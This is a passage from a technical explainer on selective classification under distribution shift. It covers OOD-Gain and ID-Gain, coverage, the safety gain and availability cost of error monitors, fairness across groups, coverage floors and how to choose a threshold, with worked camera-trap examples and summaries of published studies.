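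The uneven version is usually more useful for judging whether a rule is good enough. It uses *A*<sub>ID</sub>, the accuracy the team was used to when the classifier answered everything, which is the same for every score under comparison, whereas *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*) depends on the score. Suppose a score matches Rule F at the new site but catches errors better on familiar images, so that *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*) is 94%. Its even comparison is −9 points, worse than Rule F's −7, only because it does better on familiar images.

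The even version is more useful for diagnosis. Müller and colleagues rely on it when they prove that a good score can bring a classifier back to its familiar accuracy. Their argument has two steps:

1. Assume that, at every threshold up to some value, the accepted images from the two sources cover the same kinds of input and the classifier is equally accurate on both sets. Then *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) = *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*).
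2. If accuracy on familiar data falls as the threshold rises, a rule that accepts only low-scoring images has *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*) ≥ *A*<sub>ID</sub>. Combining the two gives *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) ≥ *A*<sub>ID</sub>, which is an ID-Gain of zero or more.

The second step is easy to satisfy, since many scores predict errors on familiar data. The first step assumes most of what a team would want to find out, and it can fail even when a given score predicts the same accuracy at the old and new sites. Suppose the classifier is 98% accurate on images with low scores and 70% accurate on images just under the threshold, at both sites. If 90% of the accepted familiar images have low scores, accuracy on them is 95.2%. If only 40% of the accepted new images do, accuracy on those is 81.2%. The even comparison is −14 points because more of the accepted new images lie close to the threshold.

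### Cases where a gain misleads

Some new domains are easier than the familiar ones. VLCS pools four collections of photographs (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007), and researchers treat each as a domain. When Müller and colleagues left out Caltech101 and rejected by maximum softmax probability, the median ID-Gain was +12 points. But the median coverage was 98% and the median OOD-Gain was only 1 point, so the classifier would have beaten its familiar accuracy by about 11 points without rejecting anything. When they left out LabelMe, the same score again had a median OOD-Gain of 1 point, at 94% coverage, but the ID-Gain was −26 points. Almost none of the 38-point difference between the two ID-Gains is due to rejection.

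A large OOD-Gain may be based on very few answers. SVIRO contains computer-generated pictures of the rear seats of ten car models, and the task is to recognise who or what is in them. With the Tesla left out, Deep-KNN did very well on both gains, with a median OOD-Gain of 21 points and an ID-Gain of zero. But its median coverage was 5%, so a car maker would get a dependable answer for only about one picture in twenty. With camera location 46 of the camera-trap collection left out, ViM had an even larger median OOD-Gain of 45 points, at 13% coverage, but still fell 7 points short of familiar accuracy. Results at this location also varied widely between classifiers. The middle 90% of OOD-Gains for Deep-KNN ran from 2 to 54 points.

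Dividing by the ceiling doesn't correct for tiny accepted sets. In the running example, a rule that accepts only ten images, all classified correctly, has an OOD-Gain of 40 points, an ID-Gain of 10 points and 100% of the possible gain, but leaves 990 images to the biologist. Luck can also produce such results. If a rule accepts five images at random, the chance that all five answers are right is about 8%. If a rule accepts nothing, neither gain is defined, because the accuracy on the accepted set is zero divided by zero. Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy to zero in that case, which would make the OOD-Gain −60 points. It seems clearer to report that the rule accepted no images.

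A better classifier can also have a smaller OOD-Gain because its accuracy has less room to rise. Suppose the team replaces its classifier with one that gets 850 of the 1,000 new images and 92% of the familiar ones right. A rule for the new classifier accepts 400 images, as Rule F did, and the classifier gets 380 of them right.

| | Old classifier with Rule F | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all new-site images | 60% | 85% |
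| Coverage | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy on answered images | 85% | 95% |
| OOD-Gain | +25 | +10 |
| Largest possible OOD-Gain | 40 | 15 |
| Share of the possible gain | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| ID-Gain | −5 | +3 |

At the same coverage, the new classifier is more accurate than the old one, both on all new-site images and on the ones it doesn't reject. But its OOD-Gain is less than half as large, so a team that chose between them by OOD-Gain would keep the old classifier.

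The same difficulty arises when a model predicts a number rather than a class. For this reason, *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), which tests models that give a range of likely values and may decline to answer, reports two comparisons. The first compares its learned rejection rule with a simple rule on the same predictor, using a measure that always lies between 0 and 1. The second is against a separately trained predictor that uses the simple rule, and the result is sharply negative on datasets where that predictor is just more accurate. OOD-Gain is likewise safest for comparing rejection rules on the same classifier.

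### How far real classifiers fall short

Rabanser and Papernot studied the selective classification gap, their term for the distance between the perfect-ordering bound and a classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage. It equals the ceiling minus the OOD-Gain, so it is 15 points for Rule F and 5.6 points for Rule S. Rule S is closer to the bound in points, even though it achieves a smaller share of the possible gain, because 85% coverage leaves less room for improvement. The gap can therefore be compared fairly only at equal coverage or when averaged over all coverages.

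They trace the gap to five sources:

- **Ambiguous inputs.** Some images do not contain enough information to settle the label, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
- **Limits of the classifier.** The network may be too simple to learn the best rule.
- **Ranking errors.** The score may place images that the classifier is likely to get wrong ahead of images that it is likely to get right.
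- **Small samples.** The threshold and the measured accuracy both come from a finite number of images. This error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number.
- **Imperfect training and distribution shift.** The training procedure may stop short of the best network, and the new data may differ from the old.

Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms, one for each source. The terms don't divide the gap exactly, and Rabanser and Papernot note that they interact, since a larger network often improves the ranking too. The inequality in their main theorem, which covers the first three sources, also fails in some cases as published. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, class 1 has a probability of 0.3 for every input, and a classifier always answers 1. It is right 30% of the time, so at 30% coverage the bound on accuracy is 100% and the gap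 is 70 points. But the formulas for the three terms give 30, 0 and 0 points. The formula for the classifier's limits gives zero even though the classifier always picks the less likely class.

If the classifier is fixed, however, their definitions divide a score's shortfall from the bound exactly into two parts. One is the ranking error, which a better score could remove. The other is the distance between the bound and the accuracy of an ideal score, which gives the classifier's chance of being right on each image but not whether it is right. For example, suppose the classifier at the new site has a 90% chance of being right on half of the images and a 30% chance on the other half, for an average of 60%. At 40% coverage, an ideal score would accept only images from the first half and reach an accuracy of 90%. No score could then recover 10 of the 15 points by which Rule F misses the bound,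 and the other 5 would be ranking error.

Their experiments measure the average gap over all coverages. Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, includes the same study and gives figures for CIFAR-100. With maximum softmax probability as the score, the average gap was 8.6 points for a small network, 3.3 for ResNet-18 and 3.1 for the larger WideResNet-50.

They also tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant so that the probabilities better match the classifier's actual accuracy. For the small network, it reduced the average mismatch between the two from 14.2 points to 0.8, but the gap only fell from 8.6 points to 8.5. The gap barely changed because, at a fixed coverage, both gains depend only on how the score ranks the images, and temperature scaling hardly changes that ranking. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks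 does change the ranking, and this reduced the gap to 6.5 points.

Rabanser and Papernot obtained similar results with Gemma 3, a language model Google released in 2025, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average gap of 10.7 points over the whole test. The gap was 1.8 points on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 31.6 points on the quarter they classed as noisiest. They attribute the difference to ambiguity in the questions.

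### The gap under distribution shift

Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of distribution shift on CIFAR-10C and Camelyon17. CIFAR-10C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with fifteen kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images for detecting cancer in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. On both, the classifier's accuracy was further below the bound after the shift. Rabanser reports an average gap of 0.4 points on undamaged CIFAR-10 images and 10.6 points at the highest severity. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that rejection "no longer isolates easy inputs" as the shift becomes severe.

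Part of that increase would have occurred even if the score had remained equally good, because the bound is further above the classifier's accuracy when that accuracy is lower. Random rejection, for example, leaves accuracy at *A* for every coverage, so the average gap to the bound is −*A* ln *A*. If accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, this gap would grow about sixfold, from 4.9 to 30.7 points, even though the score was equally useless before and after.

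On CIFAR-10C, the score nevertheless seems to have become considerably worse at ranking right answers first, though it was still much better than chance. If the classifier was about 95% accurate on undamaged images, the gap of 0.4 points there is only 8% of the gap that random rejection would give. At the highest severity, the gap is at least 29% of the gap from random rejection, whatever the accuracy *A* was, because the gap from random rejection is −*A* ln *A*, which never exceeds 36.8 points.

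A larger gap between OOD-Gain and its upper bound after a shift does not imply a smaller OOD-Gain. A classifier with 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 points from rejection, even with a perfect score. At 60% accuracy the bound is 40 points, and Rule F gains 25, which is 15 points below the bound but still more than any rule could gain at 95%.

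## Coverage and the cost of withheld answers

Rule F gains its 25 points by answering only 400 of the 1,000 new images. Coverage is the share of images that a rule answers, and it differs between datasets. The team chooses the coverage on familiar images (ID coverage), usually 95%, when it sets the threshold. It has to measure coverage on the shifted domain by running the rule on new-site images. This requires no labels, unlike measuring the accuracy gains.

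### Coverage before and after a shift

A 95% threshold does not limit the scores of unfamiliar images, so coverage on the shifted domain can be anything from 0% to 100%. At that threshold, Müller and colleagues measured a median coverage of 93% for maximum softmax probability on VLCS, 37% for Deep-KNN on the camera-trap images and 19% for ViM on the car interiors of SVIRO. The difference comes partly from the score, since maximum softmax probability accepted 85% of the camera-trap images, and partly from the domain. On OfficeHome, Deep-KNN had a median coverage of 92% when the left-out domain was ordinary photographs and 69% when it was clip art.

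*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 selective classification methods on 44 datasets. It also tested the image classifiers on images made of random pixels, for which the ideal coverage is zero. No method rejected all of these random images on every dataset, and on one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of the random images.

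ID coverage can also miss its target. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) chose a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of a network's CIFAR-10 training images, but it accepted only 82.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so a threshold set on those images is too strict for new ones. If this threshold accepted 70% of the images at a new site, a team might blame the shift for the whole drop from 95%, although about half of that drop would also have occurred on the CIFAR-10 test images.

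Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the problem by setting the threshold on separate validation images, which need no labels. With *n* such images, the probability that ID coverage misses its target by more than √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)) is at most *δ*. For 1,000 images and a *δ* of 5%, this margin is 4.3 percentage points. The bound is cautious, since the typical error at a 95% threshold would be about 0.7 points. Pugnana and colleagues also used separate data and found that coverage on test data seldom fell far below the target. Checking ID coverage on the test set is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and catches mistakes like the one above.

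### What the rule rejected

A rule that accepts everything has 100% coverage and no effect, which is why Müller and colleagues call coverage alone uninformative. Low coverage is also hard to judge without knowing what the rule rejected. With no rejection, the classifier would get 600 of the 1,000 images at the new site right and 400 wrong. A rule that rejects 600 images has 40% coverage whether it rejects all 400 errors and 200 right answers, or all 600 right answers and no errors.

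Comparing the labels with the answers the classifier would have given separates the two kinds of rejection:

| New-site images | Rule F | Rule S |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 340 | 552 |
| Answered wrongly | 60 | 298 |
| Rejected, would have been wrong | 340 | 102 |
| Rejected, would have been right | 260 | 48 |

Rule F avoids more than three times as many errors as Rule S, but it loses more correct answers for each error it avoids (0.76 compared with 0.47).

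### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The researchers who argued for targeting errors instead of outliers also proposed measures for these outcomes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, wanted measures that would also suit cars and drones, where some errors are much more dangerous than others. They assign two numbers to what happens after each prediction. The safety return adds up how safe the following moments are, and the mission return adds up how much progress the system makes with its task. They then define three averages over all inputs:

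- **Safety gain** is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety return of a perfect predictor minus the safety return with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the system without a monitor, because the safety return with the monitor cancels out.

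In the simplest case, an answer is either right or wrong and all errors are equally bad. The safety return is then 0 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the monitor rejects a right answer and 1 otherwise. Each measure becomes a share of all inputs:

| | Meaning in the simple case | Rule F | Rule S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Wrong answers avoided | 34% | 10.2% |
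| Residual hazard | Wrong answers still given | 6% | 29.8% |
| Availability cost | Right answers lost | 26% | 4.8% |

The first two rows add up to 40% for both rules, which is the classifier's error rate before rejection. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images rejected, 60% for Rule F and 15% for Rule S. Dividing safety gain by the original error rate gives the recall for errors, 85% for Rule F and 25.5% for Rule S. Dividing availability cost by the original accuracy gives the share of right answers lost, 43.3% for Rule F and 8% for Rule S.

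A positive safety gain does not mean that the rule can recognise errors. Rejecting 60% of the new images at random would, on average, give a safety gain of 24% and an availability cost of 36%, with no change in accuracy. Writing SG for safety gain, AC for availability cost, *A* for accuracy before rejection and *c* for coverage, the accuracy gain is

OOD-Gain = (*A* · SG − (1 − *A*) · AC) / *c*

For Rule F, the gain in accuracy is (0.6 × 0.34 − 0.4 × 0.26) / 0.4, or 25 points. Accuracy therefore rises only if a rule avoids more errors per right answer lost than there are wrong answers per right answer in the whole dataset. At the new site, there are 0.67 wrong answers per right answer, and the two rules avoid 1.3 and 2.1 errors per right answer lost.

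One of Guerin and colleagues' own monitors fails this test. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and evaluated two monitors on test images, some with altered brightness. One monitor looked for unusual features in the classifier, and the other in a separate network trained to reconstruct images. The first had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It rejected about 23% of the images, but the error rate among the accepted answers stayed at 32.5%. The second had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, which works out to an accuracy gain of about 5 points at 51% coverage.

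Measuring a monitor by detection errors can also greatly overstate how well it works in a whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that triggers an emergency stop. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, with various faults added to the camera image. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of only 0.065 when measured by detection errors. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and its availability cost was 0.80 when measured by how long the car kept moving. One alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so even rare false alarms greatly reduced availability.

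Withholding an answer can itself be dangerous. In the paper's last example, a drone in an emergency chooses a landing area, and a monitor can veto it. If the monitor vetoes every candidate, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when counting only the unsafe areas it caught, but only about a third (0.108 out of 0.320) when comparing where the drone would actually land, because vetoing a safe area sometimes left no better option. A camera-trap team has an easier problem because a biologist can review rejected images later.

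### Uneven coverage

All of these figures are averages over the dataset, so they can hide a class or group that the rule almost always rejects. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 new images show bobcats, and Rule F answers one of them and 399 of the other 950. Overall coverage is still 40%, but only 2% for bobcats and 42% for everything else. A team that counted animals from the answered images would underestimate the ratio of bobcats to other species by a factor of about twenty.

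Group coverage is the share of a group's inputs that the rule accepts. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured coverage and accuracy within each group on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the correct label. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

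When Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often did not benefit. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, that group's accuracy fell. On three datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%. But the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

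They explain this with the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A confidence threshold of 1 removes all inputs with margins between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

| | Group centred at 1 | Group centred at −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no rejection | 84% | 40% |
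| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 96% | 32% |
| Group coverage | 52% | 33% |

In the second group, confident errors outnumber confident correct answers by more than two to one, so removing the doubtful cases lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including this one, rejecting more cases steadily raises accuracy if it was above 50% before any rejection and steadily lowers it if it was below.

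They also compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads its rejections over the groups at random. On the worst group, the classifiers did substantially worse than the reference. Training the classifiers to minimise their loss on whichever group is worst off largely solved the problem, and rejection then improved accuracy in every group. But this training requires group labels, which a team may not have.

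Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage itself to later work. Pugnana and colleagues examined it on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. They divided the rarer class's share of accepted examples by its share of all examples. Multiplying this ratio by overall coverage gives the rarer class's coverage. At a target coverage of 70%, the average ratio was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods, so these methods answered at most about 35% of the rarer class. Only two methods, both designed to preserve the ranking between classes, rejected the two classes at about the same rate. Pugnana and colleagues warn that if a bank's model mostly declines to judge bad loan applicants, the bank's staff may come to treat a withheld answer as a sign of a bad applicant.

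The choice of score can make coverage more or less even across groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify pictures by comparing them with text descriptions. They define the coverage gap as overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group. On Waterbirds, which puts land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, they compared two scores at a target coverage of 80%. The difference between the two largest logits gave a coverage gap of 13.3 to 22.0 points. With two classes, this score ranks images exactly as maximum softmax probability does. The maximum logit gave a gap of only 4.0 to 6.2 points, but the error rate among the answers was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher. Swapping the backgrounds showed that the logit difference depends partly on whether the background matches the bird.

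Maximum logit did not have the same advantage on NICO++, which has images of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. It narrowed the coverage gap by at most 4.3 points and raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to any score also makes coverage more even but increases errors. For one of the three models on NICO++, the logit difference with added noise was at least as good as maximum logit on both the coverage gap and the overall error rate.

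Unequal coverage can be appropriate. If a classifier gets 90% of coyotes and 30% of bobcats right, a perfect error detector would accept those same percentages of each. Sahoo and colleagues show that the coverage gap is zero at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of the group, which is hard to achieve when the classifier is much better on some groups than on others. Coverage still has to be reported next to accuracy for each group, because a low error rate in the worst group may only mean that the rule rejected most of that group's examples.

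*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a confidence threshold withholds answers most often from the smallest subgroups, which tend to be minorities. The classifier has few examples of these groups to learn from. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a person then has to decide those cases without the model's help. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that withholding uncertain answers lowered overall error but didn't make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. On five of its six fairness measures, the best method was one that answered every input. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes several attempts to build fairness into the rejection rule itself, including training methods that take each subgroup's performance into account.

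One can also set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, first tested a single threshold designed to keep average error below a limit. When the mix of question groups changed, the error exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Their method sets thresholds by topic and difficulty. On a set of school science questions, it produced no violations in 500 trials for either of two language models, but the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. The method limits the error rate within each group but does not equalise how often each group gets an answer.

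### Coverage floors

A system can easily meet a limit on errors by answering almost nothing, so an organisation that wants to save work also needs a coverage floor, which is a minimum share of new inputs that the system must answer. A camera-trap team might require answers on at least half of the new images, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. Rule F misses both targets because it answers only 40% of the images and gets 15% of those answers wrong. Rule S has enough coverage, but 35% of its answers are wrong.

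Some combinations of coverage and error rate are impossible for any score. Here, even a perfect score could not restore the 90% accuracy achieved on familiar data at a coverage above two thirds. Real scores are imperfect, so their maximum coverage at that accuracy is lower.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ask when a team can guarantee both targets before it has any labels from the new source. Their procedure uses labelled familiar data and unlabelled new data to test a list of thresholds fixed in advance. If one of them passes, the procedure certifies with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, that the rule will meet both the error limit and the coverage floor on the new data. If none passes, it certifies no rule.

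Unlabelled images from the new source are enough to check the coverage floor, because counting accepted images takes no labels. Checking the error limit takes labelled images, which all come from the old source, so the procedure weights each one by how common such images are in the new source divided by how common they are in the old one. This weighting works only under covariate shift.

The amount of data required depends on the slack *s*, which is the highest coverage achievable within the error limit minus the coverage floor *β*. The number of labelled examples required grows in proportion to *β*/(*κs*)², where *κ* is how far the chance of error exceeds the limit for inputs right at the edge of the achievable coverage. The number of unlabelled examples grows in proportion to *β*/*s*². If a rule could answer at most 50% of images within the error limit, raising the floor from 40% to 45%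 would halve the slack and multiply both requirements by 4.5.

These rates assume that the team knows the weights, which in practice it does not. Liu and colleagues prove that if the team knows only an upper bound on the weights, then however much data it has, any valid procedure will refuse at least half the time under some shift, even though a suitable rule exists with slack. A finite sample can't reveal every way in which the difficult inputs might have become more common. Their implementable version therefore makes the stronger assumption that the inputs can be divided into a fixed number of cells with a constant weight in each, so it has to estimate only one number per cell.

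They compared this implementable version with an oracle version that uses the true weights, across 1,024 simulated combinations of settings. The oracle certified a rule in 583 of them and the implementable version in only 8. Neither certified a rule that broke any of the targets. In one setting, the oracle needed about 16,000 examples to certify a rule every time, and the implementable version needed about a million. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact certified rules in all 1,024 combinations, but in 662 of them its rules broke the targets significantly more often than the stated confidence allows.

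The implementable guarantee also depends on the assumption about cells. Liu and colleagues constructed a shift in which the harder inputs within a cell became more common. The procedure could not detect this shift and certified rules that did not meet the targets.

They then tried the procedure on real data, using two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about short texts. The familiar questions came from SQuAD and the new ones from NewsQA, which is based on news articles. Each model had to answer at least 60% of the new questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure approved no rule for either model in any of its 1,000 runs. Liu and colleagues then used the NewsQA labels to estimate how many questions each model could have answered within the error limit. The estimates were 5% for Llama and 20.9% for DeepSeek, both far below the required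 60%. Even with an error limit of 20%, DeepSeek would have reached only 52.5%. The simpler method approved a rule for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and 27.8% of the answers under those rules were wrong.

A refusal means that the available data do not support the guarantee, though the targets may still be achievable. Until the operator can certify a rule, every question goes to a person, so coverage is effectively zero.

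The reason for each refusal suggests what to do next. If no threshold passes the test for the floor, more unlabelled data from the new source may help. If some thresholds pass that test but all of them fail the test for errors, more labelled familiar data may help. Neither helps if the floor is higher than the model can reach, and the operator cannot learn from the procedure whether it is. On NewsQA, every refusal was due to the error test, so an operator might have collected more SQuAD labels. The later estimates suggest that these would not have helped, and that the operator needed a better model, a lower floor or a higher error limit.

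## Setting the threshold without data from the new domain

If a camera-trap team knew how accuracy at the new site changes as the rule accepts more images, it could pick the loosest threshold that keeps accuracy acceptable. But measuring this takes labelled images from the new site, and the team has none when it installs the rule. Müller and colleagues could plot such accuracy curves only afterwards, from their test labels. The team therefore has to set the threshold on familiar data and assume that some property of those data also holds at the new site.

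### The 95% threshold

The usual choice is the 95% threshold described earlier, which Müller and colleagues used for their main comparison. The team sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the rejection scores on its validation images and applies it unchanged to every image from the new site. This controls only ID coverage.

*DSDE* (2024), a paper on outlier detection, describes thresholds of this kind as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the new image comes from the familiar source, and the alternative is that it comes from any other source. The p-value is roughly the share of familiar images with a higher rejection score than the new image. If 20 of 1,000 validation images score higher, the p-value is about 2%, and the 95% threshold rejects the new image. The test limits false alarms on familiar images to about 5%, but it doesn't test whether the classifier is right about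 an image.

The 95% threshold is a convention that favours coverage, because it rejects only one familiar image in twenty. Müller and colleagues tried other percentiles and found that the comparison between scores changed little. The percentile still matters for any single rule. They looked closely at one PACS task and one camera-trap task with a single classifier. At the 95% threshold, ViM and Deep-KNN brought accuracy on the new domain close to accuracy on the familiar one. Maximum logit and a Gaussian mixture gave very high accuracy at strict thresholds but had lost more of it by the 95% threshold. A stricter threshold would have raised accuracy for those two scores, but this could be known only from the test labels.

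### When accuracy falls as the threshold loosens

Setting a threshold on familiar data makes sense only if a stricter threshold gives more accurate answers. Suppose a rule accepts *n* images with accuracy *a*, and a looser threshold adds *m* images with accuracy *b*. The new accuracy is (*na* + *mb*)/(*n* + *m*), and subtracting *a* gives

change in accuracy = *m*/(*n* + *m*) · (*b* − *a*)

Accuracy therefore falls exactly when the classifier is less accurate on the added images than on those already accepted. Rule F accepts 400 images, and the classifier gets 85% of them right. If a looser threshold adds 100 images, accuracy falls to 82% when the classifier gets 70 of them right and rises to 86% when it gets 90 right.

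This condition has to hold between every pair of thresholds for accuracy to fall steadily over the whole range. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves the equivalent statement for confidence scores. Accuracy never drops as the threshold gets stricter if and only if the model is no more accurate on inputs between any two thresholds than on inputs above the stricter one. Doku calls a range that breaks the condition an "inversion zone". The formula for OOD-Gain in terms of accepted and rejected images is the special case in which the looser threshold accepts everything.

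It is a stronger requirement that accuracy should fall input by input. Of any two images, the one with the higher rejection score would then never be the more likely to get a right answer. This guarantees a falling curve, but a falling curve does not guarantee it. Doku's counterexample involves only inputs that have probability zero, but the two conditions can differ by much more than that. Suppose a team sorts its images by rejection score and divides them into thirds:

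| Images | Accuracy on this third | Accuracy on all images accepted so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 90% | 90% |
| Middle scores | 60% | 75% |
| Highest scores | 70% | 73.3% |

The last column falls throughout because each added third has lower accuracy than the images already accepted (60% against 90%, then 70% against 75%). But a rule that accepts two thirds of the images keeps the middle third and rejects the highest, even though the classifier is more accurate on the highest. Swapping those two thirds would raise accuracy from 75% to 80% at the same coverage. A falling curve therefore means that tightening the threshold raises accuracy on the accepted images, but a different score might raise it more.

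### Why the curve can change at a new site

Doku recommends checking for inversion zones on labelled validation images before using a rule. However, this check covers only the familiar source, and a change in the mix of images is enough to reverse the result.

The two groups with normally distributed margins, introduced earlier to explain the findings of Jones and colleagues, show how. A confidence threshold of 1 raised accuracy from 84% to 96% in one group and lowered it from 40% to 32% in the other. Suppose the more accurate group supplies 90% of the familiar images but only 10% of the images at the new site:

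| | Familiar images | New-site images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no rejection | 79.7% | 44.5% |
| Accuracy on accepted images | 91.4% | 41.3% |
| Coverage | 50% | 35% |

Both columns have the same classifier, score, threshold and accuracy within each group. The team would see a gain of 11.7 points on its validation images but a loss of 3.2 points at the new site.

High initial accuracy does not rule out such reversals. In two of the datasets that Jones and colleagues studied, bird pictures and chest X-rays, the classifier correctly labelled more than half of the worst-off group before any rejection. As the threshold became stricter, accuracy on that group rose and then fell. The margins in these groups were skewed towards confident errors, so the theorem about symmetric distributions does not apply. Jones and colleagues leave open which distributions, in general, produce curves that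 change direction.

Doku found a curve that changed direction over time in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. A model predicted how users would rate films, and Doku withheld the predictions with the lowest confidence. In one test the users were new, and confidence was the number of earlier ratings of the film. In another the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, and confidence was the number of earlier ratings by the user or of the film, whichever was smaller. Doku also tried a different signal on the later ratings, the disagreement among five models trained from different random starting points. The table gives the root-mean-square error in rating points, so lower is better:

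| Predictions withheld | New users, rating counts | Later ratings, rating counts | Later ratings, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Doku's explanation is that rating counts measure how much data the model had, which is the right thing to measure when data are scarce, but a user with hundreds of old ratings may still have changed taste. The differences are small. When later predictions were withheld at random, the error varied between 1.024 and 1.028, so a single step of that size may be chance. The rise from 1.021 to 1.035 is too large to dismiss as chance.

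### Müller and colleagues' criterion and proposition

In Criterion 3.1, Müller and colleagues define a rejection score as "admissible" if accuracy on the shifted domain falls steadily as the threshold loosens, "for any distribution that undergoes a mild covariate shift".

No experiment can establish that a score is admissible, because the possible shifts are endless and a study can test only some of them. A clear failure can rule a score out, though even then someone defending the score could reply that the shift was not mild, since the criterion doesn't define how to measure mildness. Results on the 32 tasks can make it more or less plausible that a given score is admissible, but a new camera site is always a case they did not test.

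Their Proposition 3.1 describes the two ends of the curve for an admissible score:

- **Strict thresholds.** Suppose there is a threshold *t*\* such that, at every threshold up to *t*\*, the accepted images from the two sources have the same support and the classifier is equally accurate on both. Then *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) is at least *A*<sub>ID</sub> below *t*\*. Having the same support means that the same inputs can occur in both sources.
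- **Loose thresholds.** As *t* grows without limit, *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) approaches *A*<sub>OOD</sub>.

The statement about loose thresholds is true of any score, even a random one, because the rule eventually accepts everything. The statement about strict thresholds is the useful one, but its two-step proof, described earlier with ID-Gain, assumes equal accuracy instead of deriving it. Shared support alone would not imply equal accuracy, because it determines which images can occur but not how often. In the earlier example, both sites had the same two kinds of accepted image in different proportions, and their accuracies were 95.2% and 81.2%.

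That proof does not use a falling curve on the new domain (Criterion 3.1). The team needs to know *t*\*, and finding it requires labels from the new site.

There is also no reason to expect the 95% threshold to lie below *t*\*. In most of the image collections it apparently did not, since accuracy on the accepted images typically stayed below accuracy on familiar data. Accuracy would have recovered fully if the classifier had been equally accurate on both accepted sets and rejection had not lowered accuracy on familiar data.

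Müller and colleagues plotted these curves for a standard ResNet classifier with four scores on all 32 tasks. With Deep-KNN, ViM and maximum logit, accuracy fell as expected in almost all cases. With the Gaussian mixture, it did not fall as expected on some domains in VLCS, DomainNet and the camera-trap collection, and they conclude that this score is not admissible. When LabelMe was the left-out domain, accuracy did not reach its level on familiar data at any threshold with any of the four scores. Even the LabelMe images that looked most familiar were harder for the classifier than an average familiar image.

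This is good evidence that the premise usually holds for the better scores, at least for closed-world image tasks. But the evidence comes from reading plots without counting exceptions, and any such curve is noisy at strict thresholds, where few images are accepted. If a rule accepts 20 images and the classifier has an 85% chance of getting each one right, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

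### A threshold based on accuracy

Müller and colleagues also tried a threshold that gives accuracy priority over coverage. It uses labelled familiar data:

1. Train a small network to estimate the probability of an error from the rejection score alone. The network is monotonic, meaning that its output can never fall as the score rises.
2. Use this estimated error probability as the new rejection score.
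3. Set the threshold at 1 − *A*<sub>ID</sub>, the classifier's overall error rate on familiar data.

The monotonic design keeps the images in the same order, so the method only changes the threshold on the original score. It also gives predictable results for scores higher than any in the familiar data, since the estimated error can only stay level or rise.

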